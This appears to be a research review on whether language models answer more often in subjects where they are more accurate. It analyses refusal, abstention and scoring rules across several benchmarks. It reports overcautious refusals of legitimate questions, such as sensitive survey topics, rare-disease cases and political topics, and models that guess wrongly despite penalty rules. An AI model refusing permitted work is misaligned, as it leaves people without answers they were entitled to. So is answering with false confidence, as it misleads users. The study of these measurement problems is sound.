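A forced run may not correct this, because rewording a prompt does not necessarily stop a model from refusing. When Okonkwo and colleagues tried a more neutral RareBench prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 questions it had refused before. Pan and colleagues' two-pass method marks a reply incorrect if the model still declines. If the model declines because of policy, that rule would lower forced-answer accuracy most in the categories with the lowest answer rates, and so raise the correlation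 between the two.

Refusals can also reduce the correlation by lowering answer rates in subjects where the model is comparatively accurate. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They scored each answer by its closeness to the average survey response. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the questions on sensitive topics and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Among the sensitive topics, the models refused LGBTQ+ questions most often (42%) but were reasonably accurate when they answered them. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but their answers were inaccurate. Among the countries, Palestine had both the most accurate answers to sensitive questions and the highest refusal rate.

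There were only 29 sensitive questions, so the result for each topic is based on only a handful of questions. The study also followed one model, OLMo 32B, through three stages of training. Its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy score of its answers rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. Training can therefore greatly change a topic's answer rate without a matching change in accuracy.

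The topics that attract refusals differ between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biological queries than other models, which it attributes to a separate filter, while OpenAI's models more often refused outright on chemical risks. In *HealMed* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google explicitly refused only 0% to 0.44% of open-ended medical questions. Refusal rates can also vary within a broad category. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the Llama models' refusals were concentrated on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and were rare on climate, healthcare and gun control. If a benchmark grouped all seven topics under "politics", the answer rate for that category would depend on how many questions came from each topic.

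Analysts can control for policy refusals by coding them separately and leaving them out of both rates. The judge in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* records in separate fields whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer, because some replies reject a question's premise and still give a value. A second classifier sorts abstaining replies by their wording into ignorance, safety and other. It looks for safety phrases first, so it may overstate the safety share. Analysts who use similar codes should report how many questions each category loses. If a category loses nearly all of them, as RareBench did, its remaining answers are weak evidence about the category.

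Testers can miss refusals if they check only the wording of replies. Of Fable 5's 305 refusals on another text set, 266 were empty replies, which the researchers recognised as refusals because Anthropic's system returned "refusal" as the stop reason. Testers should therefore save the stop reason along with the text.

### Question format and the "unknown" option

Ling and colleagues also measured how much an "Unknown" option changes abstention in different question formats. They took 500 answerable questions from each of six datasets. Two contain true-or-false logic problems: FLD, which is machine-generated, and FOLIO, which people wrote in everyday language. The other four are multiple-choice tests: ARC (science), MedQA, MMLU and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Three models answered every question with the usual options, then again with "Unknown" added.

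| Share of questions answered "Unknown" | FLD | FOLIO | Four multiple-choice sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% | 19.4% | 0.2–3.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4% | 22.2% | 1.0–5.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 15.4% | 0.2–7.4% |

Adding an option to abstain reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on the true-or-false problems and by 1.2 points on the multiple-choice questions. The option labels had little effect. Replacing "true", "false" and "unknown" with letters changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points, and a random word such as "Cerulean" was chosen almost as often as the "Unknown" it replaced.

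The models got an average of 66% right in the forced rerun, and the highest figure for any model and dataset was 83.4%. GPT-5.4-nano got 52.5% on FLD, about what guessing would give, so its abstentions there were mostly justified.

Accuracy without the "Unknown" option is forced-answer accuracy, so the published rates are enough to calculate a category correlation for each model, treating each dataset as a category. The last column applies the standard correction for guessing, which rescales accuracy so that blind guessing scores zero.

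| Correlation of answer rate with forced-answer accuracy | Four multiple-choice sets | All six sets | All six, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Among the multiple-choice sets, all three models answered more where they were more accurate, although their answer rates varied by only a few percentage points. Adding the two true-or-false sets hides much of this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, got 78% right on FLD and 73% on LogiQA, but chose "Unknown" on 42% of FLD questions and 4% of LogiQA questions. Four data points are very few, even when three models agree, but the calculation still shows how strongly mixing formats can affect the coefficient.

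The effects of format and subject are hard to separate here because both true-or-false sets test deduction. LogiQA also tests reasoning, and models rarely abstained on it, which suggests that the subject is not the main cause. But "Unknown" may mean different things in the two formats. In a deduction problem, it can mean that the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement, and in the full FLD and FOLIO datasets it is sometimes the right answer. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Some "Unknown" replies may therefore be wrong answers to the logic problem rather than admissions of ignorance.

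Mixing question formats lowers the correlation between answer rate and accuracy if the format that invites abstention has higher accuracy, and raises it if that format has lower accuracy. Using one format throughout, or calculating a separate correlation for each, avoids this problem. The test with letters showed that relabelling the options is not enough.

The same instruction can also affect categories differently. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts that demanded an answer more or less strictly. Several models refused more often when the prompt allowed them not to answer, and Llama 2 13B then refused 74% of the items in a task about offensive language. In a task about the logical relation between sentences, the wording made little or no difference. A tester who used only the looser prompt would find a large gap in answer rates between the two tasks, and much of it would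 come from the prompt.

### Scoring rules and training

A model's threshold for answering also depends on what its developers rewarded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. A model optimised for such tests learns to answer nearly everything. If this happens equally in all subjects, their answer rates all approach 100%, and sampling noise obscures the correlation with accuracy.

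Suppose instead that a developer rewarded guessing in mathematics but caution in medicine, so the model needed more confidence to answer medical questions. If its confidence is informative, this higher threshold would reduce the correlation between answer rate and accuracy on answered questions, as in the threshold model described earlier.

One proposed remedy, called an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and co-authors tested it in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises and extends their work. Under their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention *t* points, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above *t*. This is the earlier penalty rule on a different scale. Four leading models abstained more as *t* rose, but when *t* was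 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

The score of a model under this rule is

*t* + answer rate × (accuracy on answered questions − *t*),

so a score below *t* means that its accuracy on answered questions was below the threshold. The four models responded to the rule in the right direction but still answered too many questions they got wrong.

Moon tested whether smaller open models follow such rules. In the main experiment, Moon put 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of four models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The versions came from different stages of training. Moon varied the threshold and, separately, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates.

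| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line greatly changed the abstention rate, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 left it almost unchanged or slightly reduced it. This is partly because an abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise. But that doesn't explain the first row, or the results of four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions with the line and rose by at most 3.4 points. The wording of the instruction also mattered. At *t* = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold gave 55%.

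Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but with the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" added, it answered at least 93%. The model's answer rates could therefore differ between categories just because the questions in some categories include instructions about length or format, as questions that require a date or a number might.

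These models were small, and the larger ones Kalai and co-authors tested did respond to the threshold. Still, the results show that the average answer rate depends on both the model and the prompt. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered about 9% of questions at *t* = 0.75. At that rate, a topic of 143 questions gives only about 13 answers for estimating accuracy.

To control for prompt wording, the analyst can repeat the test with several prompts and calculate *r* for each. If the order of the categories by answer rate stays roughly the same, the differences between them probably don't come from one wording. If the order changes, averaging each category's answer rate over the prompts reduces the effect of any one wording, and the analyst should report the range of coefficients as well as their average. If a prompt names the topic, as AA-Omniscience's does, the analyst should also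 run the test without the name.

### Graders and hedged answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 medical questions. It gives 60 clear answers, 45 of them right, and 20 hedged answers, 8 of them right. If a grader counts hedged answers as attempts, the answer rate is 80% and accuracy on answered questions is 66%. If the grader counts them as abstentions, the figures are 60% and 75%. If the model hedges mostly in medicine, counting hedges as abstentions therefore lowers that category's answer rate relative to the others and raises its accuracy. This reduces the correlation between answer rate and accuracy across categories if medicine already had a low answer rate and high accuracy.

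Partial answers can affect either the answer rate or the accuracy, depending on the benchmark's rules. In topics full of numbers, approximate figures may lower the answer rate on SimpleQA, but they may lower accuracy instead on AA-Omniscience, which counts partial answers as attempts.

Moon's audit shows that the choice of grader can greatly change the measured abstention rate. The main grader was a language model that judged the content of each reply. A simpler program compared answers with a list and counted an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I abstain". On 240 randomly chosen replies, the main grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, and the program 83.8%. Without the "I abstain" line, three of the four model families almost never declared their abstentions in the first sentence, so the program found hardly any. For one reasoning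 model, the measured abstention rate was 20% with the main grader and 1% with the program.

The disagreement also affected the study's conclusions. Moon tested whether models answered more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold. With the main grader, the answer rate was on average 6.2 points higher in those cases, but with the program it was 3.2 points lower.

Random grading errors weaken the correlation, while errors concentrated in particular categories can raise or lower it, as the missing confidence values in the Atlas could have done. An overall audit may miss such errors, because a sample of 240 replies spread over 42 topics averages fewer than six per topic. It is more useful to sample every category, with extra hedged, partial and empty replies, and to have people label the sampled replies without seeing the automatic grade. The analyst can then regrade everything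 with a second reliable grader and check whether *r* changes.

### Differences behind the topic labels

Two topics may also differ in where their questions came from, how hard they are and what kind of answer they require. RareBench combines cases from four sources. In the rerun with the neutral prompt, Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of the previously refused cases from one source, many of which were severe inherited disorders in children. It refused 49% of those from another source, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to the original prompt, but the counts match the rerun.) The source did not fully predict refusals, since Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases from a single source and refused the other.

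Differences in difficulty usually raise the correlation between answer rate and accuracy across topics, because harder questions tend to lower both. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, abstention on FLD rose with the number of steps in the proof (rank correlation 0.32). A correlation produced this way is real for the benchmark's questions, but it may reflect how the benchmark's writers chose them more than the model's strengths in different fields.

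Differences in answer type can produce a perfect correlation between answer rate and accuracy across topics, even if the model handles each type the same way in every topic. Suppose that, in every topic, a model attempts 80% of questions about names and would get 60% right if forced to answer them all, but attempts 50% of questions about dates and would get 30% right. A topic with 20% dates then has an answer rate of 74% and a forced-answer accuracy of 54%. With 80% dates, the answer rate is 56% and the accuracy is 36%. Across topics that differ only in their share of dates, the correlation (*r*) between the two rates is +1.

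To remove this effect, an analyst can calculate both rates for each answer type within a topic, then average them with the same weights in every topic:

adjusted answer rate in topic *j* = Σ *w*ₖ *A*ⱼₖ,

where *A*ⱼₖ is the answer rate for type *k* in topic *j* and *w*ₖ is that type's fixed weight. The same formula applies to accuracy. In the example, both adjusted rates would be equal in all topics, and the correlation would disappear. The method needs enough questions of each type in every topic. If there are too few, the regression from the previous section can include answer type and source as additional variables.

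Adjusting for difficulty is less straightforward because much of the variation in a model's accuracy between topics may come from difficulty, and the adjustment would remove it. An analyst could measure a question's difficulty by the share of other models that get it right, then compare topics at equal difficulty. The remaining correlation between answer rate and accuracy shows whether the model answers more often in topics where it does better than other models' results would suggest. The unadjusted correlation is more useful to someone who only wants to know where the model's answers are likely to be right.

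## What have measurements of language models found?

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that plots a single model's answer rate against its accuracy across enough categories for a useful test. The closest evidence either covers very few categories or averages over many models, and several otherwise suitable datasets report only answer rate or only accuracy. Most research on abstention compares different models, and a correlation across models doesn't show whether any one model answers more often in the subjects where it is most accurate.

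### Single models, category by category

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions in three categories: 143 on well-known facts, 153 on obscure facts that were probably in its training data, and 488 on events after that data ended. The model answered every question in the first two categories and 70% of those in the third. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 62%, 33% and 28%, respectively. The category correlation is 0.62, but three categories are too few to calculate Fisher's interval.

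All 147 refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly every question in that category named a year. The model never declined an obscure older question, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the date triggered the refusals, rather than uncertainty about the answer. The answer rate was therefore lower in one weak category but not in another that was almost as weak. The selection of questions also made this result more likely, since Kazei took 330 of the 488 questions about recent events from files written to provoke refusals.

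When Kazei altered the model's internal state to suppress refusals, most of the refusals became confident wrong answers, so the model had mostly been right to decline. But before the change, it had also given wrong answers to 246 other questions about recent events.

*CaptionQA* (2025) reports the only correlation found across many categories. It tests whether captions written by 24 models contain enough information to answer questions about the pictures. Across 25 categories, the rate of "cannot answer" replies correlated with difficulty at 0.68. If difficulty means a low score, answer rate and score also correlate at 0.68, with a Fisher interval from 0.39 to 0.85.

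That is fairly strong evidence of a relationship, but not that willingness to answer tracks accuracy. A "cannot answer" reply may mean that the caption left something out, rather than that the model lacked knowledge. The figures are averages over all 24 models, so individual models could differ. The score also depends on the answer rate. In one category, perception for robots and similar systems, the average score was 65.3% and the "cannot answer" rate was 36.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so declining must earn some credit. Partial credit weakens the arithmetical link between answer rate and overall accuracy, but doesn't remove it.

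The table sets these two results beside the correlations calculated earlier from Ling and colleagues' six datasets of 500 questions each.

| Model | Categories | Accuracy measure | Correlation with answer rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | On answered questions | 0.62 | Undefined |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6 | Forced-answer | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | Forced-answer | 0.49 | −0.53 to 0.93 |
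| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 6 | Forced-answer | 0.56 | −0.46 to 0.94 |
| Average of 24 models | 25 | Score with credit for declining | 0.68 | 0.39 to 0.85 |

All five coefficients are positive, but each single-model result is also consistent with no correlation or a moderate negative one. The three models in the middle rows answered the same questions, so their agreement adds little evidence. Cacioli's Atlas also covers individual models but does not report how often they answer.

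### Datasets with only half of the evidence

Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, collected data that could support a much better test. They gave 18 open-weight models 16,637 multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, an average of about 1,190 per domain. Every question included the option "I don't know". Each model's accuracy differed by 19 to 36 percentage points between its best and worst domains, which is enough variation for a correlation to be detectable. The paper's domain profiles show only accuracy, but the researchers recorded every option the models chose, so anyone with those records could count the "I don't know" choices in each domain.

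Such a test would have very little sampling noise, but only 14 data points for each model. A correlation coefficient would have to reach 0.53 to be significant, and the test would have 80% power only if the true correlation were about 0.69 or higher. Repeating it on all 18 models would add less evidence than 18 independent tests, because the models tend to be strong in the same domains. The median rank correlation between two models' domain profiles was 0.86, and psychology and behaviour was the best domain for 17 of the 18 models.

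Accuracy by domain also depended on the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. One combination of settings changed Ministral-8B's accuracy in the 14 domains by an average of 16.8 points, though the largest average change for another model was 0.9 points. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B chose "I don't know" so often that its overall accuracy was 6.6%, below the 8.6% expected from random guessing. Differences in that model's accuracy between domains would mostly reflect how often it chose to answer in each one.

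*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) measured how often Llama 3 answered, but not how accurately. It asked the model about eight metrics for each of many countries and found that its tendency to refuse or say it had no data was strongly related to a country's economic development. Only 11.4% of replies contained a figure, and the audit counted all of these as knowledge without checking whether the figures were right. It therefore can't confirm that Llama 3 knows less about the countries where it answers less often, though this may well be true.

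The ranking of categories by answer rate can also change with the set-up. *Know Or Not* (2025) measured how often a system abstained on four sets of questions about Singapore's public services, including its driving theory test and MediShield, a health insurance scheme. Without documents, the system abstained least on driving theory (0%) and most on MediShield (6.9%). With retrieved documents and a cautious prompt, it abstained most on driving theory (84%, against 69% for MediShield). Four categories are too few for a useful correlation, but the reversal shows that an answer rate measured in one set-up may not describe the same model in another.

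### AA-Omniscience

With 42 topics and a prompt that encourages abstention, AA-Omniscience is the best-suited of the established benchmarks. Its published results are mostly overall accuracy, hallucination rate and the Omniscience Index, which the current version calls the net score. An analyst can estimate the answer rate from the first two, since the hallucination rate is the share of non-correct replies that are wrong answers. If *a* is overall accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up *h*(1 − *a*) of all questions, so

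answer rate ≈ *a* + *h*(1 − *a*).

This leaves out partial answers, so it is slightly too low. The first four rows of the table use the November 2025 launch results, published by Jackson and colleagues. The last two use results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as it appeared at the start of November 2026. The two versions have different questions.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Hallucination rate | Estimated answer rate | Estimated accuracy on answered questions |
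|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 88% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 11% | 63% | 93% |

For the last two models, one of the three published scores was calculated from the other two. The net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68% imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions wrongly. These are 69% of the questions it didn't get right and about a quarter of the questions it answered.

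Partial answers account for some of the remaining error in these estimates. Every model at launch attempted at least 42% of the questions, so the true rate for Claude 4.5 Haiku must be at least 42%, not the estimated 38%.

At launch, only three models had an Omniscience Index above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The top score rose even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions for version 1.1, on which most models score lower than on the original. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

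In Jackson and colleagues' launch results by domain, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings can't show whether any of the models answers more readily in its stronger fields.

The live page doesn't publish answer rates by domain. It shows only each domain's net score, rescaled so that the best and worst models in that domain are at opposite ends of a colour scale. This makes models comparable within a domain but removes the differences between domains, which are needed to calculate a correlation across categories. A model could be marked as the best in law and still be far less accurate there than in business. The original net scores would not be enough on their own, because a score of 10 could mean 55% right and 45%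 wrong, or 10% right and the rest declined. If Artificial Analysis published both overall accuracy and the original net score for each domain, readers could calculate the answer rate, excluding partial answers, as twice the accuracy minus the net score.

### Are more accurate models better at abstaining?

Comparisons between models mostly examine whether a model declines the questions it should. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 questions were in a collection of pages from the game's wiki dating from no later than March 2025. Another 300 questions concerned features documented only later, such as the protection given by copper horse armour. The models received passages from the older pages, so the right response to the later questions was to admit that they lacked the information, but many didn't.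 Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour did not exist and would therefore give no protection, which the researchers did not count as an abstention.

Thirteen of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 40 configurations. Across these, the rank correlation between correct abstention on the 300 questions and accuracy on the 700 was −0.28 (*p* = 0.08). When accuracy counted only attempted questions, the correlation was −0.07 (*p* = 0.68). Much of the difference probably arises because the first accuracy measure gives no credit for declining an answerable question, so a model that is cautious about everything scores high on abstention and low on accuracy. For example, Trust-Align 3B, which its developers trained to abstain, correctly declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 44% of the answerable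 ones.

Neither coefficient shows whether accuracy and abstention are related across models, because the approximate 95% intervals for both include zero (−0.55 to 0.04 for the first and −0.38 to 0.26 for the second). Both intervals are also too narrow, because 26 of the 40 configurations are two versions of the same model. Adjusting for release month changed the first correlation to −0.33 (*p* = 0.04), but this is weak evidence of a relationship because the data could be analysed in many ways.

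The same experiment also shows that a change in set-up can affect both accuracy and abstention or mainly one of them. Giving the models retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 24% to 69% and correct abstention from 17% to 56%. Then letting them ask for more passages barely changed accuracy but cut correct abstention to 46%. A correlation across models reflects both such effects and differences in what the models know.

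*AbstentionBench* found that the relationship between accuracy and abstention differs between datasets. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets and measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. More accurate models had higher recall on GSM8K-Abstain, a set of school math problems, some of which lack information needed to solve them. On FreshQA, where the answers to some questions had changed since the models were trained, more accurate models had lower recall, possibly because a model that has learned more facts is more likely to have learned the outdated answer and to give it.

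Training can also improve a model's accuracy while making it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In the same study, models trained to reason at length before answering recognised, on average, 24% fewer of the questions that called for abstention than the models they were built from. This happened even in mathematics and science, where such training is meant to improve performance.

These datasets differ mainly in why a model should abstain, rather than in subject. For instance, a question may rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one collection of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Plotting all 20 datasets for one model would largely compare these reasons for abstaining, rather than the model's knowledge of different fields.

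*RefusalBench* (2025) divides its results by subject. Models answer from a supplied passage, and some passages have been altered so that they no longer support an answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the best refusal accuracy in finance, health, and law and government, but it was only about 51% in each. No model had both the best answers and the most accurate refusals in any subject, which the paper regards as evidence of a fundamental trade-off. That is a weak argument, because the same model would rarely lead on both measures even without a trade-off. If ten models had unrelated scores on the two measures, the same model would come first on both in only one subject out of ten, on average.

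### High accuracy and many abstentions in Arctic science

For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic and gave them to eight models, with "I abstain from answering" as an extra option. Readers can calculate approximate accuracy from the published rates for the version in which the right answer was among the options.

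| Model | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94% | 60% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 70% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 68% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | 92% | 34% |

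ChatGPT Astra was by far the most accurate model when it answered, but it skipped 63% of the questions. Wilcox and colleagues call these false abstentions because a correct option was available. The experiment had no run in which the model had to answer every question, so it doesn't show whether Astra knew the answers to those it skipped and abstained needlessly. Astra's accuracy if forced to answer everything could be anywhere from 34% to 97%. If it matched the 58% of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Astra would have got about 37% of the skipped questions right. Skipping them would then have lost it correct answers to almost a quarter of the whole set, but avoided a larger number of wrong ones.

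Across the eight models, answer rate has a correlation of 0.94 with overall accuracy and −0.79 with accuracy on answered questions. Differences in caution would explain both, because a more cautious model skips more questions, which lowers its overall accuracy but raises its accuracy on the questions it answers. Pan and colleagues found the same two effects when they varied their prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 is the exception in the table, since it skipped nearly half of the questions but was no more accurate on the rest than the Gemini models, which skipped 6%.

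A second version of each question replaced the right answer with another wrong one. This raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra. Whether the models abstained therefore depended much more on their general caution, or on the question itself, than on whether a valid option was present. The researchers used automated checks and had no Arctic scientists review the questions, so some of the models' errors may be faults in the question set. Because the benchmark covers a single field, it would give each model only one point in a plot by category.

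### Where correlations near 1 come from

Two sets of results contain far stronger correlations than any above, but in both, much of that strength comes from how the data were combined.

Ling and colleagues compared how often models chose an added "Unknown" option with how much accuracy changed when the option appeared. Across 18 combinations of three models and six datasets, the correlation was −0.992. Among the 12 multiple-choice combinations, it was −0.23, with an interval from about −0.71 to 0.40. The multiple-choice results cluster near zero on both measures and the six true-or-false results lie far from that cluster, so the points fall close to a line when the two formats are pooled.

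The correlation within the true-or-false results was even stronger, at −0.998, but this is partly due to arithmetic. A model loses accuracy when it declines questions it would have got right, so the loss is roughly the abstention rate times the share of such questions among those it declines. If that share is similar everywhere, the correlation must be close to −1. Here, accuracy fell by about 5.6 points for each additional 10 points of abstention. This doesn't show whether models abstain more where they are weaker.

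The second result is an *R*² of 0.995, equivalent to a correlation of 0.997, from an experiment an engineer published online in 2026. The experiment tested four models on eight topics, each a sports league, ranging from the National Football League to Finnish women's basketball. The models could search the web and had to work out each league's total playing time in one season. Each model answered each question five times in each of two runs.

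The *R*² is between average accuracy and "stability", not answer rate. Accuracy was 1 minus the relative error, averaged over the five answers. Stability was 1 minus the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. Each combination of model, league and run gave one point, and the 64 points had an *R*² of 0.94. The engineer then removed the 12 points where the model had declined to answer a simpler question about the same league from memory, and the remaining 52 had an *R*² of 0.995.

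Grouping the answers in fives produced much of this fit, because both measures are calculated from the same five numbers. Suppose four answers are right and one is 20% too high. Average accuracy is then 96% and stability is about 91%. With a 30% error, they are 94% and 87%. Any group with one such mistake falls close to the same line, whatever the topic or model. Most answers were almost exactly right, so most points cluster at the top of the line, and a few groups with large errors determine the *R*². In two of these groups, one answer gave the length of the games including stoppages instead of the playing time.

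The exceptions are groups in which a model makes the same mistake every time, which gives high stability and low accuracy. For example, one model repeatedly overestimated the number of games in Finnish women's basketball. Removing 12 points excluded cases of this kind, which are also the most dangerous for a user who relies on stability. The engineer developed the rule on half of the data and found that it worked on the other half, with errors of at most 3.6%. But the second half had the same arithmetical link, so this doesn't show how well stability would predict accuracy without that link. A better test would measure stability on one set of five answers and accuracy on another, and use several questions per league instead of one.

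The simpler questions come closer to testing how strong models are in each category. Models declined them more often for the three leagues with the least web coverage, and Gemini 3 Flash was least accurate on the playing-time question for those same leagues. This fits the idea that models answer less where they know less, but Gemini 3 Flash never declined a question, so the low accuracy and the refusals came from different models.
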